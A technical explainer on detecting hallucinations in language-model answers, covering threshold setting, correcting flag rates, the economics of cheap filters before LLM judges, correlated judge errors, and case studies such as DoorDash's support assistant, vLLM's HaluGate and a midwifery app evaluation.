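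1. Score the 99 answers and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold.
3. Flag any new answer that scores at or above it.

The 99 sorted scores leave 100 gaps, counting the ones below the lowest and above the highest. A new hallucination's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five gaps lie below the threshold, so the detector has a 5% chance of missing the hallucination.

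For other sample sizes, the rank is 5% of (n + 1), rounded down. Sinha's formula rounds up, which allows a miss rate of 5.2% with 600 examples. The difference is tiny, but the 95% guarantee no longer strictly holds.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 99 hallucinations that the developer might have collected. With any one set, the real recall will usually be between 90% and 98%.

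A target of catching 95% of hallucinations doesn't limit false alarms. A detector with random scores could meet it by flagging 95% of all answers, and Sinha's detector did no better on HaluEval. A developer who is more worried about false alarms can limit the false positive rate instead by running the same procedure on answers without hallucinations.

### When the data change

The argument about the 100 gaps works only if new hallucinations come from the same mix as the 99 that set the threshold, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A change in the kind of hallucination violates this condition, and can easily happen when a developer upgrades the answering model or users start asking about something new. A change in the base rate alone doesn't violate it, because the threshold is set using only hallucinations.

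In Sinha's tests, the same detector needed a threshold of 0.474 on Natural Questions, where the wrong answers were taken from other questions, and 0.060 on HaluEval. Sinha didn't test either threshold on the other dataset, but the published means and spreads allow an estimate if the scores roughly follow bell curves. The 0.474 threshold would catch only about 15% of HaluEval's hallucinations. The 0.060 threshold would flag about 95% of the sound answers in Natural Questions, where the 0.474 threshold flagged none.

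Calibrated probabilities are more fragile, because a change in the base rate alone makes them wrong. The odds formula can correct for that change, but not for a change in the scores that hallucinated or sound answers get.

Ayoobi and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure this kind of stability, because users have to set a threshold before they know what text they will receive. They find each detector's best threshold separately for each type of text and record how much the false positive rate at those thresholds varies. A standard deviation of ten points halves the detector's stability score. They multiply this score by the weighted average of recall, so a detector can't make up for instability by ranking well on each type of text. None of the hallucination benchmarks described above includes a comparable measure, though one would be easy to add.

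For now, the main protection is to label a fresh sample after every change. This is slow when hallucinations are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a team would have to label nearly 5,000 random answers to find 99 hallucinations. The two postgraduates who annotated HalluHard answers needed around ten hours for ten answers, which contained a little over 120 claims. Many teams will probably settle for a smaller sample and a less certain estimate of recall.

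### Estimating the hallucination rate from flags

A detector can also help to estimate how often a model hallucinates, but its flag rate is not the answer. The detector with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate would flag 20% of the answers from a model that never hallucinated. In general, the flag rate F is:

F = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction and use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

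p = (F − f) / (r − f)

If the detector flags 26% of answers, p is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%. The raw flag rate overstates p by a factor of 2.6.

The corrected hallucination rate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If a developer estimated a false positive rate of 20% from 200 sound answers, the true value could easily be between 14% and 26%, and the corrected hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. Labelling more sound answers would narrow this range, but running the detector on a million more answers wouldn't. If the correction gives a negative number for a large sample, the assumed false positive rate must be too high for these answers.

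Leaderboards can have the same problem. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that Vectara's original leaderboard measures hallucination with the company's own detector, HHEM, so its hallucination rates are flag rates. Correcting them would require HHEM's error rates on the same kind of summaries. The correction can depend heavily on those error rates, as the two tests of HHEM on RAGTruth's question-answering part show. If HHEM had the 52% recall and 7% false positive rate found in one test, a flag rate of 10% would mean a hallucination rate of about 7%. If it had the 73% recall and 62% false positive rate found in the other, a flag rate of 10% would be impossible, because HHEM would flag 62% of answers even if none were hallucinated.

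## When does a weak detector pay as a first-stage filter?

A weak detector is worth running before a stronger check when the stronger check is expensive, hallucinations are rare, and a missed hallucination does little harm. In the example below, a filter that wrongly flags 57% of answers without hallucinations still saves 41% of the judge calls. The cascade catches 312 hallucinations, compared with 335 if the judge checked every answer, so the choice depends largely on how much harm the 23 additional misses would do.

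### The break-even rule

In the simplest cascade, the filter runs on every answer and passes only the ones it flags to a second check by a judge or a person. An answer counts as hallucinated only if both flag it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Base rate |
| r₁, f₁ | Recall and false positive rate of the filter |
| r₂, f₂ | Recall and false positive rate of the second check |
| c₁, c₂ | Price of running each of them on one answer |
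| M | Cost of one missed hallucination |
| A | Cost of one false alarm |

In these symbols, the filter's flag rate is:

q = r₁p + f₁(1 − p)

Suppose the two stages err independently, so that the second check is as likely to catch a hallucination that the filter cleared as one that it flagged. Compared with running the second check on everything, the cascade then has four effects per answer:

- It saves (1 − q)c₂ in second checks.
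- It avoids f₂(1 − f₁)(1 − p) false alarms, each worth A.
- It adds the filter's price, c₁.
- It misses r₂(1 − r₁)p more hallucinations, each costing M.

The cascade is the better choice when the savings are larger than the costs:

(1 − q)c₂ + f₂(1 − f₁)(1 − p)A > c₁ + r₂(1 − r₁)pM

A hallucination that the filter clears never reaches the second check, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the filter's, even if the second check is perfect. If the two stages make errors independently, the cascade's recall is the product of their recalls, r₁ × r₂, which is lower than either when both are below 1.

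Some cascades send only the answers with middling scores to the second check and flag those with very high scores without checking them again. This can catch hallucinations that the second check would have missed, but the cascade will still miss any that the filter clears.

### A worked example

Sinha suggested putting a cheap filter in front of an LLM judge but didn't test the combination. The published error rates on HaluEval allow an estimate. The filter here is the pair of entailment models, with 93.2% recall and a 57% false positive rate, and the judge is GPT-4o-mini, with 67% and 7%. With 10,000 answers, a base rate of 5% and independent errors, the results would be:

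| | Judge everything | Filter, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | 10,000 | 5,881 |
| Hallucinations caught, of 500 | 335 | 312 |
| False alarms | 665 | 379 |
| Precision | 34% | 45% |

The cascade saves 4,119 judge calls but misses about 23 more hallucinations than the judge alone. If we ignore false alarms and the cost of running the filter, the cascade is worth using only if a miss costs less than about 180 times as much as a check. At 0.1 cent per check, the limit is 18 cents per miss. If a person does the second check for $5 and makes the same mistakes as the judge, the limit is about $900. If that person never missed a hallucination, the limit would fall to about $600, because all 34 hallucinations the filter clears would then count as extra misses.

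A third option is to check nothing. The cascade makes 5,881 checks to catch 312 hallucinations, or about 19 checks for each one, so checking nothing is cheaper if a miss costs less than 19 times as much as a check. The cascade is therefore the cheapest of the three options when a miss costs between 19 and 180 times as much as a check, or roughly $95 to $900 at $5 per check.

False alarms can cost much more than judge calls. Suppose a judge call costs 0.1 cent but each false alarm takes $5 of someone's time. The cascade then saves $4 in judge calls and $1,430 in false alarms, which raises the break-even cost of a miss from 18 cents to about $63.

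The filter's cost matters when the judge is very cheap. Sinha paid about 0.01 cent per judgment, so judging all 10,000 answers would cost $1, and the filter would save 41 cents of that. At the prices estimated earlier, running one small text-checking model on 10,000 answers costs between 21 cents and $1.38, and this filter uses two, so it could easily lose money with such a judge. With GPT-6 Sol as the judge, the filter would save about $17 of the roughly $41 it costs to judge 10,000 answers.

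The limit of 180 checks is very uncertain because it is based on a small sample. Sinha's published rates are consistent with a test of 150 answers in which the filter missed 5 of 73 hallucinations. With those counts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 97%, which puts the limit between about 80 and 400 checks.

The limit also depends heavily on the base rate:

| Base rate | Judge calls saved, of 10,000 | Extra hallucinations missed | A miss must cost less than |
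|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,264 | 5 | 940 checks |
| 5% | 4,119 | 23 | 180 checks |
| 20% | 3,576 | 91 | 39 checks |
| 50% | 2,490 | 228 | 11 checks |

The limit falls because the share of cleared answers that are hallucinated rises, from 0.2% in the first row to 14% in the last.

### A filter that saves nothing

Cosine similarity with BGE embeddings had slightly better recall in Sinha's test (94.3%), but it also flagged every sound answer. In the same example, it would send 9,972 of the 10,000 answers to the judge. The remaining 28 or so would all be hallucinations, and the judge would have caught about 19 of them.

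This filter is better than checking everything only if a miss is less than 1.5 times as bad as having to run a check, and in that case checking nothing is better still. The filter is therefore never the best option, however bad a miss is. The same is true of any filter whose recall is no higher than its false positive rate. Sinha's test was small enough that the true false positive rate could be 99%, but even then the limit would rise from 1.5 to only 6 or 7.

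Cascades that send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge can fail in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models, describes a cascade whose first judge performed close to chance and passed between 92.3% and 100% of the items to the stronger judge.

### A fixed checking budget

Many teams can't check every answer. If a team has reviewers for only 500 of its 10,000 answers, the 500 that the filter selects have to contain more hallucinations than 500 picked at random, which would contain about 25 at a base rate of 5%.

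A filter's lift, r₁/q, is the factor by which hallucinations are more common among flagged answers than among all answers. Sinha's pair of entailment models flags 59% of the answers and catches 93% of the hallucinations, a lift of 1.6. The table compares this pair with cosine similarity and two stronger detectors, using their published error rates on RAGTruth. It assumes reviewers make no mistakes and choose at random among the flagged answers.

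| Filter | Answers flagged, of 10,000 | Hallucinations among them, of 500 | Lift | Found in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random checks) | not applicable | not applicable | 1.0 | 25 |
| Cosine similarity | 9,972 | 472 | 0.9 | 24 |
| Two entailment models | 5,881 | 466 | 1.6 | 40 |
| LettuceDetect | 1,340 | 391 | 5.8 | 146 |
| pplx-decider | 630 | 345 | 11 | 274 |

The last two rows come from a different test set, and LettuceDetect was trained on similar data, so the exact gaps mean little. But the comparison still shows that the best filter depends on how many answers can be reviewed. If the second check can cover everything the filter flags, high recall is valuable. With only 500 reviews, most of the answers the entailment models flag will go unread, so their extra recall is useless and a low false positive rate helps far more.

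Lift can't exceed r₁/f₁, which is about 1.6 for the entailment models, however rare hallucinations are. The filter may still be worth using, because running it on all 10,000 answers probably costs less than one $5 review, and it finds about 15 more hallucinations than random checks do. Reviewing the highest-scoring answers first could find even more if the scores rank the flagged answers well.

### Do both stages miss the same hallucinations?

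The worked example assumed that the filter and judge err independently. If the judge would also have missed all 34 hallucinations that the filter clears, adding the filter loses no detections. If the judge would have caught all 34, the cascade catches 301 hallucinations, and the limit falls from 180 checks to 121. Shared misses therefore make the filter look better compared with judging everything, though the cascade and the judge alone both still miss those hallucinations.

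The filter no longer reduces false alarms, one of its main benefits, if it flags every sound answer that the judge would wrongly flag. The cascade then has 665 false alarms, the same as the judge alone. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, models this overlap as the share of first-stage errors that the judge repeats. When that share reaches 100%, the second stage adds nothing.

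Shared misses do the most harm when a team relies on one detector to catch what the other misses, for example by flagging an answer if *either* detector flags it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how well this works when text passes through four roles in turn, all played by GPT-4o-mini. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer edited the result. Software altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output, mostly by 15% to 40%.

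GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims without any source, and a separate program compared the numbers with reference values. The last column below shows the share the two would catch together if their misses were independent. At the first stage, for example, the miss rates are 28% and 8.1%, so the combined catch rate would be 1 − 0.28 × 0.081, or 97.7%.

| Text checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matching | Either one | Either one, if independent |
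|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Reviewer's version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 83.8% |

The two methods' misses are almost exactly independent for the plain figures, but in the final report 24% of the errors get past both methods, compared with the 16% expected if the misses were independent. This is probably because some errors become hard for any method to find. If someone enters Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, a program can check the number against the filing. Once the error has become "an 8.3% increase" in a paragraph about supply chains, the program may have nothing to match it against, and the judge may not flag it.

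The same overlap helps a cascade that requires both flags. In the final report, the two methods both catch the same 42% of errors, compared with the 34% expected if they caught errors independently. The cascade still catches fewer errors than the judge alone, which catches 51%.

These rates probably won't carry over to ordinary hallucinations, because software inserted the errors and the number-matching program had access to the correct values, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. Singh and Pawar also give no false positive rates for this experiment. In their table, the two methods together caught 97.7% of the altered numbers at the first stage and missed about eight, although they say every one was detectable there.

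Their advice to check early is sensible, though a second experiment supports it less strongly than they claim. With a check after each role, 16.2% of the errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. But the earlier checks also told the next model what to correct, while the final check could only report errors, so some of the difference comes from the corrections.

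### Using one language model to check another

Two LLM judges miss more of the same errors than a judge and a number-matching program do. Singh and Pawar also gave the researcher's altered figures to four other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 errors and Qwen3.5-397B missed 45. Both models missed the same 30 errors, compared with about 12 expected if their misses were independent. Across all six pairs of models, shared misses were 1.6 to 2.4 times as common as expected under independence.

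Adding more judges therefore helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is also the task of an entailment model. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of those 51 may be debatable, because human annotators disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of the sample.

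*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten open models together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closest to testing a cheap filter followed by an expensive judge. It compared two decision models, jev and pplx-decider, with three fast LLM judges on 5,003 judgments about essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. When jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the verdicts were independent of jev's. For pplx-decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

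A cascade from a decision model to one of these judges was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Most of these judgments are quality ratings, and the models may all be stricter than the human raters, so the overlap could be smaller for factual errors. A cascade could still save a lot of money, because the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

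*Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs materially from the first, for example by using another provider's model, a different type of evidence, or a fixed rule that checks something directly. The results above suggest that changing the provider helps least. If the filter compares an answer with the retrieved documents, searching other sources or recalculating the figures is more likely to catch what it missed than having another model read the same answer and documents.

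### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

Filters based on token probabilities or disagreement have a more specific weakness. They clear answers that the model is sure of, including wrong ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the AUROCs were:

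| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If newer models follow the same pattern, an uncertainty-based filter will lose recall as the answering model improves.

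Darshan and colleagues found a similar gap in four language models, each tested on three question sets. When they scored answers by how much three samples disagreed, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that varied between samples and 0.34 to 0.55 for errors that repeated. This is close to true by definition, because they also used agreement to sort the errors into the two groups. So they kept the groups fixed and scored the full responses by differences in wording or in embeddings. The AUROC was still lower for repeated errors in all 12 tests, by 0.13 to 0.29 with wording and 0.08 to 0.26 with embeddings.

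Another control used separate samples for sorting and scoring. The gap remained on two question sets but almost disappeared on the third. The share of errors that count as repeated is also uncertain. For one model, it fell from 65% to 20% when Darshan and colleagues required the answers to entail each other. In one of their examples of a repeated error, a model says three times that it can't determine the answer, which many people wouldn't call a hallucination.

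With a false positive rate of at most 30%, their own, more elaborate detector caught 92% of one model's varying errors on trivia questions but 58% of the repeated ones. Most of the errors were repeated, so its overall recall was 66%. If this detector were the first filter, a second stage couldn't catch the other 34%, because only flagged answers would reach it.

A model can even be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then made it get some of them wrong by adding text before the question, such as a child asking for help with a school project. For between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so a filter with that threshold would clear them.

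With Mistral's instruction-tuned model on trivia questions, 36% of these confident errors appeared under both of two different introductions, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors, so chance alone doesn't explain them. The models date from 2024, and Simhi and colleagues deliberately chose introductions that cause mistakes, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in normal use.

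A second model can help because models often don't repeat each other's mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The overlap between LLM judges is large, but judging an answer is a different task from producing one. A model that would never have invented a particular date may still accept it in a fluent answer. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by training a probe on the second model's activations instead of asking it to judge the answer.

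Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a signal designed for repeated errors. They add random noise to the question's embeddings and measure how much this changes the gradient, which shows how the model's weights would have to move to make its answer more likely. They hypothesize that the gradient is less stable under noise for memorized mistakes than for well-learned facts. They report better results than entropy-based detectors, but the method needs extra computation for gradients and access to the model's weights, so it can't run on a closed model.

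### When to use a filter, and when to leave it out

A filter is a reasonable choice if it meets these conditions:

- Its recall and false positive rate come from labelled answers like the ones it will check, with the threshold fixed beforehand.
- The share of answers it clears, multiplied by the price of a second check, is well above its own price.
- A miss costs less than the break-even limit even at the low end of the plausible range for recall.
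- It catches confident errors in the test, not just uncertain ones.

If a missed error could injure someone, the second check should read every answer, as long as it costs no more than a few dollars, since a wrong drug dose can cost far more than $900. A filter is also a poor choice when the second check is very cheap or when a large share of answers are hallucinated. A team without its own labelled answers should start with random checks, because it can't know whether the filter is any better.

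A team that wants to guarantee a certain recall has to allow for misses at both stages. If each stage misses at most 5% of all hallucinations, the cascade misses at most 10%, however much their errors overlap. This limit holds only if each stage's own guarantee does. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) tested cascades in which weaker judges pass the cases they can't decide to stronger ones. With a calibration method that wasn't valid for the individual judges, the cascades met their target in only 64% to 76% of trials, instead of the intended 90% or more. With valid guarantees at each stage, they met it in 91% to 95%.

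### Auditing the cleared answers

Once a cascade is running, nobody sees what the filter misses unless someone reads a sample of the answers it clears. In the worked example, the filter clears 4,119 answers, of which 34 (0.8%) are hallucinated.

This share is all that a team needs for a simple version of the break-even rule. Let h be the share of cleared answers that are hallucinated. Clearing one answer saves c₂ and loses h × r₂ × M on average, so, ignoring false alarms and the filter's price, the filter pays as long as:

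h < c₂ / (r₂M)

For example, if a review costs $5, the reviewer never misses anything and a miss costs $300, h has to stay below 1.7%.

Suppose the team reads 400 randomly chosen cleared answers and finds three hallucinations. The estimate of h is 0.75%, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%, so the team can't tell whether the filter pays for itself. If the team read 1,000 answers and found eight hallucinations, the upper end would be 1.6%, just below the limit. Those reviews would cost $5,000, about a quarter of the $20,600 that the filter saves on 10,000 answers. If a sample contains no hallucinations, the upper end is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so if the team finds none in 300 answers, h is probably below 1%.

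The audit needs a person or a much stronger check than the judge in the cascade. On the 4,119 cleared answers, the GPT-4o-mini judge would flag about 23 of the 34 hallucinations but also 286 sound answers, so the number of flags would be almost useless for estimating how many hallucinations the filter missed. If the judge tends to miss the same hallucinations as the filter, it would find even fewer than 23.

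Auditors can read a larger share of the answers that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, but they also need to sample the lowest scores, because an uncertainty-based filter gives confident errors low scores. They then have to weight each group by the share they read. Suppose they read 200 of the 1,000 answers closest to the threshold and 200 of the other 3,119. Each hallucination they find represents five in the first group and about 16 in the second, so finding one in each would give an estimate of about 21 misses in total.

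Checking a small random sample every week is also the easiest way to notice that the filter has stopped working. The team should start a new count when the answering model, the documents or the filter changes.

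## What have two-stage systems achieved?

Two-stage systems can greatly reduce the number of answers an expensive detector has to check, but little published evidence shows how many hallucinations they miss. Of the five systems below, only DoorDash's support assistant was serving real users. The company reports 90% fewer hallucinations but doesn't explain how it measured the reduction. None of the five reports includes a controlled comparison, in live use, between a two-stage system and a strong detector that checks every answer.

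### DoorDash's support assistant

DoorDash's delivery workers, whom it calls Dashers, can ask a chatbot for help during a delivery. The chatbot summarizes the conversation, looks for similar past cases, and answers from the help articles that resolved them. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, describe how the company checks these answers. DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated guardrail model, but it slowed responses and used so many tokens that it was too expensive. The company replaced it with two checks:

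1. A similarity check compares the answer with one stretch of an article at a time, like a window sliding along the text. An answer that closely matches goes to the Dasher.
2. An LLM evaluator reads the answers that don't match. It also gets the articles and the conversation, and judges whether the articles support the answer, whether the answer fits the conversation, and whether it complies with company policy.

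If the evaluator rejects an answer, the chatbot can try again or hand over to a human agent.

Jia and colleagues say that this system cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't say what the original hallucination rate was, how many answers were counted, over what period, or who decided which answers were wrong. DoorDash staff read thousands of transcripts while developing the chatbot's quality monitoring, and a team reviews random samples, so the company may have good data. But they don't say whether the 90% figure comes from those reviews.

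It also leaves out the share of answers that fail the similarity check, so readers can't tell how much the cascade saves. DoorDash's 90% reduction in hallucinations is possible whether the evaluator reads few of the answers or nearly all of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. To cut that to five, the similarity check has to flag at least 45 of the 50, because any it clears go straight to the Dasher. Sinha's detector, which combined similarity with two other scores, would have flagged enough of them on two very different test sets. The evaluator would have read about 48 of the 1,000 answers on the swapped-answer set, but 997 on HaluEval, where the detector flagged every sound answer.

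The answers DoorDash needed to catch were probably more like the swapped answers. Jia and colleagues were mainly looking for answers unrelated, or only partly related, to the help articles. They attribute these answers to outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash that the model picked up in training from sites such as Reddit and Quora. Answers based on that information are likely to describe different steps from the article, in different words. A support chatbot can also stay close to the wording of its articles, so its sound answers should get high similarity scores.

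A small error, such as telling Dashers to wait ten minutes for a customer instead of five, would probably pass the similarity check and so never reach the evaluator.

The 99% figure is harder to explain. In the system as described, only the evaluator checks compliance, so the similarity check would have to flag at least 99% of the severe violations. Jia and colleagues also say that an answer must pass every test before a Dasher sees it, so DoorDash may have a separate compliance check for all answers.

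Language could also affect the evaluator's workload. The articles are in English, but many Dashers prefer another language. Unless the similarity model works well across languages, many good answers in Spanish, say, would fail the similarity check and go to the evaluator.

Judging every answer has become much cheaper since 2024. Running a similarity check before pplx-decider would save almost nothing, but running one before a more expensive judge with higher recall could still save more than it costs.

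### HaluGate

In December 2025 vLLM, an open-source project that develops software for running language models, introduced HaluGate. It checks answers that a model bases on the results of a tool, such as a database search. In one example, the tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model says that it was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate works in three steps:

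1. A classifier reads the user's question and decides whether it asks for facts. Requests for poems, opinions or code skip the other two steps.
2. A token detector modelled on LettuceDetect compares the answer with the tool's results and marks unsupported spans, here "1950" and "500 meters".
3. An entailment model compares each marked span with the tool's results. If they support the span, HaluGate drops the flag. Otherwise it labels the span as a contradiction or as unverifiable.

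In vLLM's example settings, a flagged answer still goes out, with a warning that the receiving software can act on. A developer can choose to block the answer instead.

The classifier never sees the answer, so it can only predict whether a check is worthwhile. vLLM reports 96.4% accuracy on validation data. Most of the fact-seeking examples came from question-answering sets such as TriviaQA, while the examples that weren't fact-seeking included story prompts and descriptions of code. Such different sources are easy to tell apart, so the classifier may do worse on a request like "Write a short article about the Moon landing." Exempting code is also risky, because Claude Opus 4.5 made errors in more than a quarter of its coding responses on HalluHard.

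The token detector has an F1 of 59%, and about a third of its flags are false alarms, according to vLLM. These figures imply a recall of about 53%, so for every 100 hallucinated spans, the detector catches about 53 and wrongly flags about 27 sound ones. If the entailment model removed all 27 false alarms and kept all 53 correct flags, the F1 would rise to 69%. That is the maximum, because the entailment model can't recover the 47 hallucinated spans that the detector missed.

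Recall for whole answers is probably higher, since finding one error is enough to flag an answer. LettuceDetect likewise did much better on whole answers than on exact spans. vLLM reports no accuracy for the three steps together and none for an LLM judge on the same answers, so its claim that the entailment step "turns a mediocre detector into an actionable system" is still untested.

The latency figures are more detailed:

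| Step | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Question classifier | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extracting the tool's results | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Token detector | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Entailment model | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Sum | 76 ms | 162 ms |

The 162 ms total probably overstates the 99th percentile for the whole process, because all four steps are rarely slow at once. But long sources take more time. The token detector alone needs about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms for 16,000. Even 365 ms is far below the 2 to 5 seconds that vLLM reports for GPT-4 as a judge.

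vLLM also credits the question classifier with an efficiency gain of 72.2% when about 35% of queries aren't factual. That can't be right if the gain means detection time, because skipping 35% of the checks saves at most 35% of the work, and the classifier itself takes time. At the median latencies, checking every answer takes 64 ms per query. Running the classifier first takes 12 + 0.65 × 64 = 54 ms on average, a saving of about 16%. With 16,000 tokens of context, the saving would be about 32%.

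### MAM-AI

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, used a two-stage detector to help choose the language model for a medical assistant app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The app, also called MAM-AI, runs on an Android device without an internet connection and answers from clinical guidelines. The detector isn't part of the app, and a planned field test with nurse-midwives didn't go ahead.

Three models answered the same 2,989 questions under three prompts, which produced 26,901 answers. Each model received guideline passages already rated as highly relevant, so poor search results couldn't cause the errors. Lynx, the detector from Patronus AI, marked every answer as a pass or a fail. GPT-5 then read the failed answers and sorted them by cause. Contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations, but omissions and refusals didn't.

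The first detector in this design is sensitive but not cheap. The version of Lynx that Ren used has 70 billion parameters, about 160 times as many as the entailment model in HallDetect. Even so, GPT-5 had to recheck only about 1,600 answers, or 6% of the total.

The table shows the results for two of the prompts. The revised prompt, which the app uses, tells the model to give concrete treatment steps before referring a patient to a doctor. The last column adds an estimate of the hallucinations that Lynx missed.

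| Model and prompt | Lynx failures | Hallucinations according to GPT-5 | Hallucination rate | Rate with estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 169 | 79 | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4, revised | 132 | 99 | 3.3% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 3n, original | 248 | 187 | 6.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3n, revised | 326 | 193 | 6.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, original | 85 | 75 | 2.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, revised | 119 | 111 | 3.7% | 83.7% |

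GPT-5's sorting of the failures showed that, with the revised prompt, Gemma 4's hallucinations rose from 79 to 99 while its omissions and refusals fell from 90 to 33. Lynx's verdicts alone would have shown only the drop in total failures, from 169 to 132.

Ren reports a precision of 0.36 to 0.57 for Lynx. Precision calculated from the published counts is higher, between 0.47 and 0.93 across all nine combinations of model and prompt. The counts leave out a few failures that GPT-5 couldn't classify, but these are unlikely to explain the gap.

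The number of hallucinations Lynx missed is more important. To estimate it, Ren had GPT-5 read 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed for each combination. For Gemma 4 with the revised prompt, the estimate implies that about a fifth of the passed answers contained hallucinations, so Lynx would have caught only about one in seven of all hallucinations. The sample is small, but even the low end of the plausible range means Lynx missed more than 300, compared with the 99 that the two stages found.

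Ren doesn't trust these estimates and reports the lower rates as the main result. Ren argues that GPT-5 marked sound medical details as unsupported whenever the three supplied passages didn't mention them, and that longer answers contain more such details. Qwen's results support this. Qwen wrote the longest answers, and with the third prompt it had the lowest hallucination rate before the correction (0.97%) and the highest after it (96.0%).

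This is a good reason not to read 96% as a rate of medical errors, but a weaker reason to dismiss the misses. Ren's definition of hallucination includes clinical claims that the passages don't support, so a detail that isn't in the passages counts as a hallucination even if it is correct. Lynx may have missed a great many of these.

The misses could also affect the comparison between models. With the third prompt, the corrected estimate is lower for Gemma 3n (47.2%) than for Gemma 4 (53.9%), although Ren says the corrected estimates show Gemma 3n hallucinating more under every prompt. The two-stage results are therefore less decisive than they look, but Gemma 4 may still have been the right choice because it also did better in a separate test of dangerous advice.

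Some failures came from the guidelines. In 16 cases, two of the supplied passages disagreed, so an answer that followed one contradicted the other. For example, one source recommends repeating emergency contraception if the patient vomits within three hours, while the World Health Organization recommends repeating it if she vomits within two hours.

Ren also considered a filter for the app itself that needed much less computation, using the similarity between the question and the retrieved passages to decide when to answer without them. Similarity separated relevant from irrelevant passages with an AUROC of 0.72. But in a test on 300 questions with Gemma 3n, it was no better than chance at predicting whether the passages would improve the answer (AUROC 0.50), so the app doesn't use this filter.

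### HalluScan's router

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, proposes a router that chooses one detector for each answer. It isn't a cascade, because no answer goes on to a second detector, but it also tries to reserve the expensive methods for risky answers. A classifier built from decision trees estimates the risk from features such as the topic, the length of the answer, and whether it contains numbers or citations. The router then chooses as follows:

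| Estimated risk | Detector | Share of answers | Extra model passes | AUROC on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Entailment model | 40% | 0 | 0.584 |
| Medium | Self-consistency (compares sampled answers) | 25% | 5 | 0.638 |
| High | Self-evaluation (the model rates its own claims) | 35% | 5 | 0.688 |

The router needs an average of three extra passes per answer, compared with five for running self-evaluation on everything, which is the reduction of about 1.7 times that Cherif reports. The estimated AUROC falls from 0.688 to 0.634. Semantic entropy, which also needs five samples, scored only 0.527, even after Cherif reversed its scores because they ran in the wrong direction.

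The saving may not be real. Cherif defines self-evaluation as the model rating the claims in one finished answer, which should take one extra pass. The router would then average 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.6 extra passes per answer, while running self-evaluation on every answer would take only one and be more accurate.

The AUROC of 0.634 is an estimate, not a test result. It is the average of the three detectors' AUROCs, weighted by the share of answers each receives:

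0.40 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.638 + 0.35 × 0.688 = 0.634

Cherif calls this an upper bound, but the true figure could be higher or lower. AUROC also compares answers scored by different detectors, whose scores aren't on the same scale. The entailment model's scores average about 0.9, while most self-consistency scores are between 0.1 and 0.3. Without a correction, an answer that the router rates low-risk would therefore usually get a higher hallucination score than one it rates medium-risk.

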